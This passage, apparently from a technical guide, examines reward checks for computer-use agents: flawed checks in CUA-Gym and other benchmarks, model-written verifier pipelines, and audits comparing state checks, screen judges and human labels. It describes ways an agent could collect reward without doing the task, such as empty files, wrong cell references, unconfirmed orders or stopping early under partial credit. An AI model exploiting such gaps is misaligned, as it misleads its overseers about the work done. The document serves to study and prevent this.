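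A check can score the initial state correctly and still reward the wrong work. In a *CUA-Gym* task for the code editor VS Code, the agent must associate two file types with particular languages. The check gives a score of 0.35 if the settings contain any file association, even an irrelevant one. Designers should also test a check on states that contain likely mistakes.

The repaired burger formula would fail some of these tests. It gives full reward for a burger left in the cart, though the instruction was to order it. It may accept a chicken burger, and it penalizes a correct burger if another dish contains onion. A stricter version reads the placed order:

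```python
def reward(order):
    if order is None or order.status != "confirmed":
        return 0.0
    if [item.dish for item in order.items] != ["beef burger"]:
        return 0.0
    return 0.5 if "onion" in order.items[0].ingredients else 1.0
```

### Several correct results

The golden state is usually only one of several correct results, so a check that requires an exact match will reject the others. A check based on superficial similarities can accept wrong results.

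Both problems occur in a *CUA-Gym* task that asks the agent to pad employee numbers to five digits with the spreadsheet function TEXT. The golden state uses the formula `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`, which turns 42 into 00042. The check requires each formula to start with TEXT, contain five zeros in a row and refer to the right cell. The formula `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))` gives identical results, but a column of them would earn only 0.3, for the cell references. The formula `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` wrongly gives six-digit numbers, but a column of them would earn 1.0 because six zeros contain five.

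Testing the computed results would resolve both cases. Wei and colleagues do this in a sales commission task where the rate is 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% for sales below 10,000. Their checks confirm that the first row contains an IF formula and compare the computed values for low, middle and high sales. The agent can pass with the conditions in any order, but not by typing in the first rate. A stronger test would change a sales figure, recalculate the sheet and check whether the commission updates correctly.

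Numerical values need a tolerance. One *CUA-Gym* task asks for page margins of 1.5 cm, which the spreadsheet stores as about 0.591 inches, and the check accepts values within 0.02 inches. The agent must also highlight in yellow every expense whose stated dollar amount is off by more than a cent, and there are six. The check accepts a range of yellows, which is sensible because the user doesn't care about the exact shade. However, it only counts yellow rows, so highlighting any six would earn full credit, even though the user cares which rows are highlighted.

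The same reasoning applies when the instruction leaves a choice open. If an agent must schedule a meeting with Sarah next week, the check should test that the chosen time is free for both people, not that it matches the Tuesday morning slot in the golden state. If the designer can't state a condition that covers all the acceptable results, it is better to make the instruction more specific.

### Late, cached and misleading values

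A check with the right conditions can still read the wrong value, because a desktop program may not have saved the agent's edits, or a web application may show a change before its server has stored it. The LibreOffice checks in *CUA-Gym* send Ctrl+S, wait 0.8 seconds and read the file. If the save command fails, the script prints a warning and grades the old file. Reading the file repeatedly for a few seconds would be safer than one fixed wait. If saving is part of the task, as in the commission task of Wei and colleagues, the evaluation program's own save can let an agent pass without having saved the file.

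Spreadsheets add the problem of cached results. By default, openpyxl returns a cell's formula, such as `=SUM(A1:A10)`, and not its result. With `data_only=True`, it returns the result that a spreadsheet program last saved, but not the formula. A check that needs both must load the file twice. Many golden states come straight from a script, so they contain no saved results. A check on results would pass an agent that worked in LibreOffice but fail the golden state, unless LibreOffice had also recalculated and saved the golden state's file. This may be why the check on employee numbers tests the formula's text.

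*CUA-Gym* lists other ways in which spreadsheet files mislead a program:

- In a merged cell, only the top-left cell holds the value, and the others appear empty.
- The visible background color is in a field called `fgColor`, short for foreground color.
- Setting `showDropDown` to false makes the drop-down arrow appear.
- A file can define a filter without hiding any rows until LibreOffice opens it.

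VS Code's settings file may contain comments, which a standard JSON parser rejects, so the check for the file-association task removes them first. If it did this by deleting everything after two slashes, it would also truncate any web addresses in the settings. The parser would then reject the file, and a correct rollout would earn 0.

The data may also be stored somewhere the check's author didn't expect. Wei and colleagues describe a task in the photo program darktable in which the agent correctly imported, tagged and rated three images. The check queried one database for the tags, but darktable keeps their definitions in another. The query failed because the table didn't exist, and the check counted this as four failed conditions out of ten. In training, this correct rollout would have earned a reward of 0.6.

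The scripts in *CUA-Gym* have a similar weakness, since a condition that raises an error earns no points. This keeps training running but turns a fault in the check into a false negative. If a table is missing and the agent could not have removed it, the rollout should be marked invalid, so that the trainer discards it and repairs the check. If a document won't open because the agent corrupted it, the rollout should still score 0.

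### When partial credit helps

All-or-nothing rewards work poorly on hard tasks. If the policy completes a task 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no successful rollout, and the policy learns nothing from them. With partial credit, a rollout that finished half the task can rank above one that did nothing. This helps most when each rewarded condition is a real step toward the goal, as when an agent must copy a table into a spreadsheet before it can add formulas and a chart.

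Cao and colleagues support this argument with 1,000 final states that a screen judge had marked as failures. Their reward functions gave three-quarters of these states scores from 0 to 0.6, including values such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They interpret the differences as degrees of progress. However, an intermediate score can also come from a condition that was true from the start, as with the empty cart, so varied scores alone do not show that the signal is useful.

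Partial credit can also make stopping early the better choice. The *CUA-Gym* expense task has six weighted conditions, and an agent that does everything except the pie chart earns 0.85. Suppose the agent then has probability p of adding the chart successfully and probability d of ruining the workbook and scoring 0. Trying changes its expected reward by 0.15p − 0.85d, so stopping is better if d is more than about 0.18p. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the unfinished workbook already scores 0, so trying to add the chart can't lower the agent's reward.

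How strongly training reinforces the last step also depends on how it computes the advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts earn 0.85 and one earns 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the complete rollout an advantage of 3.87, the same as if the other 15 had scored 0. *CUA-Gym* only subtracts the mean, because dividing amplifies noise when rewards are nearly equal. The complete rollout's advantage is then 0.14, compared with 0.94 if the others had scored 0, so the last step gets much less reinforcement.

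Average reward can also be much higher than the share of tasks completed. On the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of tasks but had an average reward of 88.4%, so its incomplete attempts averaged about 63%. The smaller open model Qwen-3.5-27B completed 32.3% of tasks and had an average reward of 59.4%, so its incomplete attempts averaged about 40%. These are test results, not training results, but they show how much reward unfinished work can earn. A trainer should therefore track full completion separately, as Cao and colleagues do by counting a task as successful only when its reward is exactly 1.

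The check can give partial credit but reserve most of the reward for completion. If f is the weighted share of conditions met, the reward could be 0.3f + 0.7·[all conditions met]. This would still rank incomplete attempts, but the workbook without a chart would earn about 0.26 instead of 0.85. Trying to add the chart would then be worthwhile unless the agent was almost three times as likely to ruin the workbook as to succeed.

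There is little direct evidence on how much partial credit helps computer-use agents. *CUA-Gym* reports no run with all-or-nothing rewards for comparison. When Cao and colleagues compared their code-based reward with a screen judge, they changed both the source of the reward and how finely it was graded, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

For some tasks, a partly correct result is worse than none. A burger with onions is useless to a customer who is allergic to them, and a payment to the wrong person deserves no partial credit. If a wrong order earns 0.5 and no order earns 0, an agent that can't find the onion setting will learn to order anyway. In such cases, the wrong order should score no more than the initial state. If rewards can't go below 0, both will score 0, so the reward won't favor doing nothing over the harmful action.

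## Having models write the checks in bulk

A careful state check covers only one task, and *CUA-Gym* estimates that an expert needs hours to write the check along with the task's instruction and set-up program. Every new application also has its own file formats and ways of reading state. At two hours a task, the 32,112 tasks in the paper's dataset would take one person about 32 working years.

A model can write the same programs for cents, but it has trouble testing them. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating checks, points out that a coding agent normally catches its mistakes by running tests, but when it writes a check, there are no attempts yet to run the check on. The check therefore has to be tested on example states. The easiest to obtain are the initial state, which should fail, and the golden state, which should pass, and the published procedures rely mainly on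 these.

### Why one model should not write both sides

Suppose a model writes a script that creates the golden state for the printer-paper task by inserting an order numbered PO-1001 into the database, then writes a check that looks for PO-1001. The check passes the golden state and fails the initial state, so it seems sound. But an order placed through the website gets whatever number comes next, so the check rejects it. *CUA-Gym* gives this as its reason for having separate agents build the golden state and write the check. When one agent does both, the check tends to test how the golden state was built rather than whether the task was done.

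A single author also repeats its own misunderstandings. If it takes "two boxes" to mean one pack of two, its golden state will contain the wrong order and its check will accept it. Two authors working separately may disagree, which exposes the mistake, but this depends on how independent they are. In *CUA-Gym* both authors are copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both read the same task description and the same notes on the application. A wrong expected value in the description will therefore reach both.

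### The procedure in CUA-Gym

Before any checks are written, a model draws up a tree of each application's features and writes tasks across the whole tree. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end branches. A filter then removes near-duplicate tasks. To avoid tasks that are merely easy to check, Wei and colleagues have their model propose tasks from what users might want before it considers which queries exist. If no query can read the outcome of a good task, the system adds a new query.

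*CUA-Gym* then uses three agents. The Generator builds the two states, the Discriminator writes the check, and the Orchestrator runs the process without writing any scripts. They handle each task as follows:

1. The Orchestrator starts two virtual machines, one for the initial state and one for the golden state.
2. The Generator writes a script for each machine and runs it there.
3. The Discriminator writes the check and runs it on both machines.
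4. An automatic scan searches the check's code for forbidden patterns.
5. The Discriminator writes a review with the two scores and any faults it found. The Orchestrator accepts the task if five conditions hold, and otherwise starts another round, up to a limit of five.

The five conditions are:

- the script for the initial state runs without an error;
- the script for the golden state runs without an error;
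- the golden state scores exactly 1;
- the initial state scores exactly 0;
- the check contains no forbidden pattern.

One published trace shows the loop working well. The task was to store two named scenarios in a workbook, "Optimistic" and "Pessimistic", each with five budget figures. The Generator's script gave both scenarios the pessimistic figures. The check awarded 0.30 for the names and 0.35 for each correct set of figures, so the golden state scored 0.65. The review identified the faulty scenario and listed the correct figures. The Generator then fixed its script, and the second round passed.

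In that case the Generator was wrong and the check was right. The procedure works less well when the check is wrong, because the review goes to the Generator. When the golden state scores below 1, the Generator's instructions are to "fix golden_patch to match what the reward expects". If the Discriminator had misread the task, the Generator could pass the check by making the golden state wrong in the same way. Agreement in the first round is therefore better evidence that the check is right than agreement in the fourth. *CUA-Gym* reports that tasks that still fail after five rounds mostly have ambiguous instructions or cannot be done.

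The golden state also comes from a script that writes files or data directly, and no agent has yet done the task through the interface. The conditions show that a state with full reward exists, but a computer-use agent may be unable to reach it.

### Forbidden patterns

The scan combines text matching with an analysis of the code's structure. It rejects six patterns:

- the check sets a variable such as `chart_verified` to true without testing anything;
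- it gives a variable a placeholder value and later awards points for it, with no test in between;
- it returns 0.5 or 1 without inspecting the environment;
- it awards points because a file exists, without reading the file;
- it runs an outside program, whose output may vary or be easy to fake;
- it awards points after a comment such as "assume X is correct", with no code that tests X.

*CUA-Gym* prints two examples that the scan rejects:

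```python
chart_verified = True
if chart_verified:
    score += 0.5

if os.path.exists('/home/user/report.xlsx'):
    score += 0.3
```

The chart example would usually fail even without the scan, because it gives the initial state 0.5 as well. The scan is needed when such a line comes after a genuine test that stops the initial state from reaching it. The file example is more dangerous. If the report doesn't exist at the start, the check correctly gives the initial state nothing and the golden state its 0.3, so only the scan prevents an agent from earning the points with an empty file.

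The scan recognizes code patterns, so it can't determine whether a test is adequate. For example, the pipeline accepted the published file-sorting check even though that check never reads a file's contents.

### What the Discriminator may read

*CUA-Gym* calls the separation between the two agents an information barrier, but describes it inconsistently. In the pseudocode, the Discriminator reads only the instruction, the task description and the notes on the application. According to a table of access rights in the same appendix, it can also read the state of both machines after the Generator's scripts have run.

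The agents' prompts show that the table is correct. The Orchestrator gives the Discriminator the connection details of both machines, which the Discriminator is prompted to explore through an interface that exposes only their state. It may not read the Generator's scripts or working folder. The barrier therefore hides how the Generator made the golden state, but the Discriminator can still inspect that state and fit the check to it.

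The published expense task shows how the Generator and Discriminator can agree on something the user did not ask for. The agent is told to create a workbook called `global_expenses.xlsx`, but the Generator's script names the file after the task's ID. The Discriminator's check looks for that name first and the requested name second. The Discriminator may have found the ID-based name on the golden machine or followed a shared naming convention. Either way, the golden state scores 1 even though its file name doesn't match the instruction. An agent that uses the requested name is not penalized, but only because the check accepts both names.

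A Discriminator with no access to any machine would make many trivial mistakes, such as looking in the wrong folder. Under a stricter barrier, the Discriminator could explore the initial machine to learn the paths and formats, but not the golden machine, where its finished check would run. A score of 1 on the golden machine would then be stronger evidence, though more rounds would probably fail.

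*CUA-Gym* supports the existing barrier with examples from early prototypes rather than measured error rates. In those prototypes, the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts and wrote checks like the two above. The paper acknowledges that the barrier and the scan still let through some loose checks.

### A vote and a trial run

Tasks that pass the loop go to a panel of models from different developers. Each model votes to keep the task, rewrite its instruction or reject it. The panel cannot change the states or the check, so a task with a fault in either is rejected unless rewording the instruction can resolve it. For example, if a check wrongly requires standard delivery, the panel can add "with standard delivery" to the instruction. According to the appendix, panel members read the whole task, including the check, but the printed prompt asks them whether the reward is valid and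 lists only the instruction and the two set-ups as input. The panel rejected about 3,100 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times as a computer-use agent. The state check scores every rollout, and so does a screen judge, which sees the final screenshot and a list of acceptance criteria. *CUA-Gym* compares the two average scores:

| Average scores over the trial runs | What happens to the task |
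|---|---|
| Both between 0 and 1, and close together | Accepted |
| Both 0 | Removed as probably impossible |
| Both 1 at the first attempt | Kept only in part, as probably too easy |
| Far apart | Returned to the Discriminator, and dropped after two failed revisions |

The trial runs provide the first evidence that an agent can do the task through the interface. They removed another 1,278 tasks, or 3.8% of those that had passed the vote, and left 32,112. Since the vote had rejected 8.5% of the tasks it received, about 36,500 must have passed the loop. *CUA-Gym* describes the 1,278 as tasks that the agent couldn't solve or solved trivially, so the figure doesn't show how often the state check and the screen judge disagreed, which would be a better measure of the quality of the checks.

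Comparing averages can also hide disagreement. If the state check passes only the first two of four rollouts and the judge passes only the last two, both averages are 0.5 and the task qualifies, although the two scores disagree about every rollout. Comparing the same scores rollout by rollout would catch this. Even then, a strong agent makes fewer mistakes than a policy early in training, and different ones, so the trial runs may never reach the states that a loose check would wrongly pass.

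*CUA-Gym* puts the cost of an accepted task at about 11 cents in model fees and 32 cents for 45 minutes on two virtual machines, or roughly $14,000 for the dataset. The fee estimate is based on about 10,000 input tokens per task, which is too few to include the trial runs, since an agent reading dozens of screenshots would use far more. Models trained on these tasks improved on benchmarks, which suggests that many of the checks are usable but doesn't show how many are wrong.

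### Lighter procedures

Cao and colleagues have one model write the imitation app, its reward function and the test script. Before the script runs, the model reviews its own code and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the implementation is right. Unlike *CUA-Gym*'s golden script, the test script follows a correct path through the interface, so it shows that the controls work.

However, testing a check with a correct path does not show whether an incomplete path would earn less. In a published example, the task is to look up tomorrow's weather in the Chinese city of Lvliang. The specification awards 0.6 for opening the city's page and 1 once tomorrow's forecast is selected or visible. The generated code awards 1 as soon as the agent opens the page, on the assumption, stated in a comment, that the page will show tomorrow's weather. This may be true of the app, but a scripted path through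 the city's page to the forecast would pass even if it were false.

Chae and colleagues use a single prompt to request 50 tasks for a cloned site. The model writes each task's instruction, the query that computes its answer, and the judge. Running the query doesn't confirm that the judge tests everything in the instruction, and several of the published judges do not:

- One task asks the agent to sign in, save two products and report how many saved items there are. The judge accepts the answer "2", which an agent could guess from the instruction without saving anything.
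- Another asks for Microsoft's ticker symbol, which a model can give from memory without opening the site.
- A third asks how severe a drug interaction is and what the site advises. The judge looks only for the word "minor".

*Anchor* (2026) takes the opposite approach to *CUA-Gym*. It generates the task and its check from one formal specification, so the two cannot become inconsistent, and a solver finds a solution that provably meets the specification. On 300 business-software tasks, an agent that did nothing always scored 0, and replaying the solver's solution always earned full reward. When a test reveals an error, the developers can correct it once, in the specification or in the code that translates the specification, and regenerate every affected task. But if the specification contains a wrong business rule, the task, the solution and the check will all follow that rule, and both tests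 will still pass. A separately written check might expose the error.

### Two states out of thousands

In the file-sorting task, each of the six files can be on the desktop or in any of three folders, so there are 4,096 possible arrangements. *CUA-Gym*'s conditions specify the score for two of them. A program that passed or failed each arrangement by coin toss would satisfy both conditions one time in four.

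Real checks are not random, and testing the two endpoints catches serious faults, such as a wrong file path, credit for doing nothing, or a requirement that even the golden state fails. But a policy still learning the task will mostly finish in one of the other 4,094 arrangements, such as with three files moved or one file in the wrong folder. The published check scores these sensibly because it tests each file separately, which the five conditions did not require.

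Other published checks are less carefully written. The check for padding employee numbers looks for the text "A2" in the first formula, so it also accepts "A20". A column of formulas that point to the empty cells A20, A30 and so on would give every employee the number 00000 and earn full reward. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, but other checks accept more likely mistakes. The expense check accepts any multiplication as the formula that verifies the dollar amounts, so an agent that multiplies the wrong columns still gets the points. In a page-setup task, any image on the sheet earns the 0.4 meant for a watermark.

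The same gaps can appear in a check for the printer-paper task. Suppose the initial state has no new orders, and the golden state has one confirmed order for two boxes with standard delivery. The instruction says nothing about delivery. The Discriminator examines both machines and writes:

```python
def reward(db, start_time):
    score = 0.0
    orders = db.orders(placed_after=start_time)
    boxes = sum(o.items.get("printer paper", 0) for o in orders)
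    if boxes >= 2:
        score += 0.5
        if orders[0].delivery == "standard":
            score += 0.5
    return score
```

If both set-up scripts run, this check meets all five conditions. It gives the initial state 0 and the golden state 1, and every point depends on a real test of the database. The scores for other final states are much worse:

| Final state | Reward given | Correct reward |
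|---|---|---|
| No order (initial state) | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, standard delivery, confirmed (golden state) | 1 | 1 |
| Two boxes, standard delivery, payment failed | 1 | 0 |
| Forty boxes, standard delivery, confirmed | 1 | 0 |
| Two boxes and a stapler, standard delivery, confirmed | 1 | 0 |
| Two boxes, express delivery, confirmed | 0.5 | 1 |

Training would favor the order with the failed payment over the correct order with express delivery if both appeared in the same group. The trial runs might reveal the delivery fault if the strong agent happened to choose express, because the screen judge would pass a rollout that the check scored 0.5. They would probably miss the payment fault, since payments in a clone rarely fail unless its builder makes them fail. A capable agent would also be unlikely to order forty boxes.

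*VerifierBench* (2026) found similar faults when it tested model-written checks on a range of valid and invalid solutions to agent tasks. The checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In cases the researchers examined closely, the checks required things the task did not. The models had tested them only on solutions that met those extra requirements, or had never confirmed that any valid solution passed. These checks did not go through *CUA-Gym*'s pipeline, so its error rates may differ. But testing a check on a golden state built to satisfy it cannot reveal an unnecessary requirement either, because the golden state meets that requirement too.

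Finding these faults requires testing more states. For the terminal tasks described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers gave an adversarial agent a list of known tricks and removed every task on which it earned full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. *Anchor* flags any rollout that passes the check with a result better than the solver's proven optimum, which should be impossible. Both methods look for false positives, so they would miss the rejected express order. Catching that error requires testing a second correct solution that differs from the golden state wherever the instruction leaves a choice.

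A pipeline like *CUA-Gym*'s could add another agent that reads the instruction but not the check, and writes a few near misses and at least one alternative correct result. The Orchestrator would accept a check only if it scores all of these results correctly. In a clone, each extra test needs only a request that injects the state and another run of the check. For most desktop tasks, a script can create the test by editing a copy of the golden file.

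## Measuring how often the check is right

Testing a check on near misses shows which errors it can make, but how many it makes in training depends on the states in which the policy's rollouts end. A check that accepts orders with failed payments does no harm in a clone where payments never fail, but it does a lot of harm if one payment in five fails. To measure the error rate, a trainer has to label finished rollouts by hand as having done the task or not, then compare those labels with the check's results.

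### How to audit a check

It helps to score the same rollouts with a screen judge, which works from different evidence. Where the judge and the check disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The audit has five steps:

1. Save the evidence from each rollout: the instruction, the actions, every screenshot, the state diff and, if possible, a snapshot of the final state.
2. Run the state check and the screen judge on every rollout, counting only full reward as a pass, and sort the rollouts into four groups by the two verdicts.
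3. Draw a random sample from each group, spread over as many tasks as possible.
4. Have two people label each sampled rollout independently, without seeing either verdict.
5. Count the false positives and false negatives of both methods, then read every disagreement to find its cause.

Measuring how often the check is right requires more labels than "success" and "failure". *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine failures, correct results that the check rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. Without a label for broken tasks, an impossible task counts as the agent's failure and the check looks right. For example, one *OSWorld* task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

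Labelers also need to see both the screenshots and the state diff. Dong and colleagues had two language models label the same rollouts with and without screenshots. Without them, one model found 8 wrongly rejected rollouts instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Screenshots alone can also mislead people, since the thank-you page in the printer-paper example doesn't show whether the payment went through.

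Two labelers will sometimes disagree, and some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A low value often means that the instruction is ambiguous, in which case no check can be right about it.

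The groups in step 3 differ in size, so the counts need weights. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 rollouts and labels 50 from each group:

| State check | Screen judge | Rollouts | Successes among 50 labeled | Estimated successes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 300 | 48 | 288 |
| Pass | Fail | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Fail | Pass | 150 | 15 | 45 |
| Fail | Fail | 500 | 1 | 10 |

The estimates add up to 373 successes and 627 failures. The check passed 32 of the failures, a false-positive rate of 5%, and rejected 55 of the successes, a false-negative rate of 15%. The judge's false-positive rate is 19% and its false-negative rate is 11%. Counting the 200 labeled rollouts without weights would put the check's false-positive rate at 21%, because the sample contains a far higher share of disagreements than the policy produces.

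The last row is the least certain. One success in 50 is compatible with a true share of about 0.4% to 10%, or 2 to 52 rollouts in that group. The check's false-negative rate could therefore be as high as 23%, so the trainer should do any further labeling there, even though the two methods agree.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of these results. If a policy completes 10% of its tasks, a check that fails everything is 90% accurate. The share of passes that are real successes, called precision, also depends on the policy. With success rate s, false-positive rate f and false-negative rate m, it is

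precision = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f]

If a check passes 5% of failed attempts (f = 5%) and rejects 10% of successful ones (m = 10%), then 95% of its passes are correct when the policy succeeds half the time. When the policy succeeds 5% of the time, as it might early in training on hard tasks, only 49% of passes are correct. The error rates can also change as the policy starts to reach different end states, so one audit before training is not enough.

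### Checks compared with human labels

Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison on desktop software. They had people label completed rollouts of 120 tasks and scored the same rollouts with their state checks and a language-model judge. The judge read the agent's actions to find the relevant steps, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The state check matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 88–97% and 71–86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

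The design favored the state checks in two ways. First, both methods used the same list of conditions, so the comparison mostly tested whether each could correctly judge if a condition was met. Neither method would detect a user requirement missing from the list. Second, the team had removed tasks with conditions that a program could not reliably test. The result therefore applies to tasks chosen because their outcomes can be read from state, which is also how a trainer would choose them.

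Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone rollouts from six benchmarks. Between two and four graduate students labeled each one and settled disagreements by discussion. For the 205 rollouts from *AndroidWorld*, the paper also scores the benchmark's own state checks, which its developers wrote by hand. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

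| Source of the verdict | Failures wrongly passed (of 127) | Successes wrongly failed (of 78) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 1 | 10 | 94.6% |
| Screen judge using GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 92.2% |
| Screen judge using GPT-5.2 | 4 | 19 | 88.8% |
| Screen judge using Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18 | 5 | 88.8% |

The state check almost never passed a failed rollout, but it rejected about one success in eight, twice as many as two of the judges did. Overall, it was only 2.4 points more accurate than the best judge. The last two judges were equally accurate but made nearly opposite errors, so an audit should report both how often a check passes failures and how often it rejects successes.

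Some of the ten apparent false negatives may not be real. The students saw screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning but not the phone's storage, so they could have missed cases where the screen looked right but the stored data was wrong. Rechecking all ten against the phone's final state would show which ones the check got wrong.

Hand-written checks for a well-known benchmark are probably better than most. The checks that a model wrote for Chae and colleagues' cloned websites did much worse. The four students who rated the clones judged only 76% of these checks correct, and with just 30 examples, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The students' mean agreement on the yes-or-no questions was κ = 0.61. If agreement on this question was the same, the two students assigned to each example would have disagreed on roughly four of the 30 checks, which adds to the uncertainty.

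Many of the faults came from the resets that lost the random seed and left the check with an outdated answer, so fixing the resets should raise the figure considerably. The paper does not divide the errors into false positives and false negatives. An outdated answer would mostly cause false negatives, because the check rejects an agent that correctly reports the new cheapest apartment, and a wrong answer is unlikely to match the outdated one.

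### Auditing only the failures

Dong and colleagues looked for false negatives in 150 published rollouts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled all 150. Two groups of people then labeled the 74 rollouts on which the models had disagreed in some way and 30 of the 76 on which they had agreed. A majority vote settled disputes, and the other 46 kept the label the models had agreed on.

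Across the five benchmarks, 16 of the 150 failures (10.7%) were correct results that the evaluator had rejected, and another 7 came from broken tasks. The two benchmarks that rely most on backend state gave different results:

- On *OSWorld*, the checks had wrongly failed 8 of 57 rollouts (14%), typically because the agent had reached a valid solution that the check did not allow for.
- On WorkArena, whose checks read records in the business platform ServiceNow, the audit found no wrongly failed rollouts among 24.

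The samples are too small to show that WorkArena's checks are better. The 95% interval for the error rate in *OSWorld* runs from about 7% to 25%, and WorkArena's result of no errors in 24 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. As a rough rule, zero errors in n cases rules out rates above about 3/n. Showing that a check errs less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 cases without an error.

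The result also depended on the labeler. On the 104 rollouts that everyone labeled, the share of failures called wrong or broken ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. These were deliberately difficult cases, so labelers would probably agree more on an ordinary sample. Still, an audit with a single labeler could easily be off by a factor of two.

The 14% error rate is the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Calculating the share of correct work that the checks rejected also requires knowing how many rollouts passed and how many of those passes were right. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the check passes 70, all correctly. If 14% of the 30 failures are really successes, the check has rejected about 4 of 74 successes, or 6%. If it had passed only 10 tasks, again all correctly, and the same share of the 90 failures were successes, it would have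 rejected more than half of the correct work. This audit left out the passes, so it provides no evidence about false positives.

### Comparisons without human labels

Two other studies compare state checks with screen judges but have no human labels for the rollouts in question. Cao and colleagues had their best agent attempt 149 tasks in imitation apps. The screen judge passed 107 rollouts and the code check passed 73, counting only a reward of exactly 1 as a pass. At least 34 rollouts passed the judge but not the check. The paper's only example of this disagreement is the ride-hailing task with the wrong intermediate stops.

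Cao and colleagues conclude that screen judges often pass incomplete tasks. They note that when the same agent attempted the tasks in the real apps, people passed 42% of the attempts, which is much closer to the check's 49% than to the judge's 72%. But these were different rollouts in different software, and the agent might have found the imitations easier. About one in six of the team's imitation apps also never passed its own test. If that share held among these 149, about 26 of the apps were suspect, and their code may have withheld the reward from correct rollouts. The judge was probably too lenient, but some of the 34 disagreements may be the check's mistakes.

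The same paper compares the judge and the code reward on 2,000 end states. Half are the judged failures mentioned earlier, and three-quarters of those had a code reward of 0.6 or less. The other half passed the judge, and more than three-quarters of those had a code reward above 0.8. The two methods evidently measure related things. An audit would look for errors among the remaining states in each group, but nobody labeled them. The sample also contains equal numbers of passes and failures, so its overall agreement rate would need weighting to describe the agent's usual rollouts.

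*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple screen judge and a model-written state check on three benchmarks, including ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific desktop software. Both methods used the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash. For the state check, the model wrote one script per task, and each script ran once on the final state.

| Benchmark | Judge: false positives | Check: false positives | Judge: false negatives | Check: false negatives |
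|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AndroidWorld* | 15.4% | 16.9% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| *OSWorld* | 27.9% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 40.0% | 27.5% |

Access to state reduced false negatives on all three benchmarks but hardly changed false positives. On *AndroidWorld*, the model-written check passed 16.9% of failed rollouts, whereas the benchmark's hand-written checks passed 1 of 127 in the data from Wang and colleagues. The two figures come from different agents and reference labels, so they aren't precisely comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how carefully a check is written matters at least as much as the data it can read. A stronger model, or one that tested its scripts first, would presumably write more accurate checks.

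Sun and colleagues used each benchmark's official state check as the correct answer. If the official check wrongly rejects a valid solution, a method that accepts it is counted as having made a false positive. On *OSWorld*, Dong and colleagues found that 14% of recorded failures were valid solutions that had been wrongly rejected. If the same share held here, and both methods accepted all of those solutions, about half of their apparent false positives on that benchmark would be correct verdicts. The official labels may also favor the model-written check, since two programs that read the same final state can miss the same things.

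### Errors that only one method makes

Wang and colleagues also examined the rollouts that screen judges find hardest. They ran five judging methods with the same underlying model and collected the cases that at least four of them got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as that model, there were 48 such cases, of which 30 were false negatives. Seven of these were caused by an "invisible state change", meaning that the agent had done the task but no screenshot showed the result. In one, the agent had to add several songs to a music player's queue. It added each song from a menu and never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the songs in it. A state check could read the queue from the app's data.

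In another 12 cases, the evidence was on an earlier screen, but the judges relied too heavily on the last one. More careful judging could correct those errors, but it couldn't detect a change that never appeared on screen.

With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the same five methods produced 78 hard cases, and 71 were false positives. Often the judges ignored a condition in the instruction, for instance by accepting any parking lot when the task specified the nearest one. In other cases, they accepted partly finished work. In one rollout, the agent had typed a note with the right name and text but not saved it. The editor looked correct, and only the missing file showed that the task had failed.

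Wei and colleagues describe similar near misses on the desktop. An agent told to put "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent spreadsheet cells typed both words into one cell, which looked almost the same in a screenshot. In terminal work, the decisive error message may have scrolled off the screen. How often a judge makes such mistakes depends heavily on its design. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 1–8% for its judge, compared with over 30% for earlier ones. A state check can therefore outperform a weak judge without being very accurate itself.

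A screen judge can catch faults that the check's author never thought to test for. Suppose the task is to make a chart of monthly sales for a report, with both axes labeled. The check confirms only that the sheet contains a chart and that the chart uses the right cells, so it gives full reward even if the agent leaves out the axis labels. A judge that has the instruction and a clear screenshot could catch the missing labels, as well as a title that covers half the data or an error dialog in front of the window.

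The file stores the axis labels, so the author could add a test for them once someone pointed out the gap. Other visual conditions are harder to compute, such as whether an arrow in Draw.io visibly joins the right two boxes. For those, the screenshot may be better evidence even when the whole backend is readable.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can help because they have different gaps. Sun and colleagues' system inspects both the interface and the stored data. Its false-positive rate was 7.7% on *AndroidWorld* and 13.9% on *OSWorld*, about half that of either simple method. Part of the improvement comes from rollouts on which the system gave no verdict (18% and 22%, respectively), which the paper counts as failures. Its overall accuracy was still the highest on both benchmarks.

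### Using disagreements to repair the check

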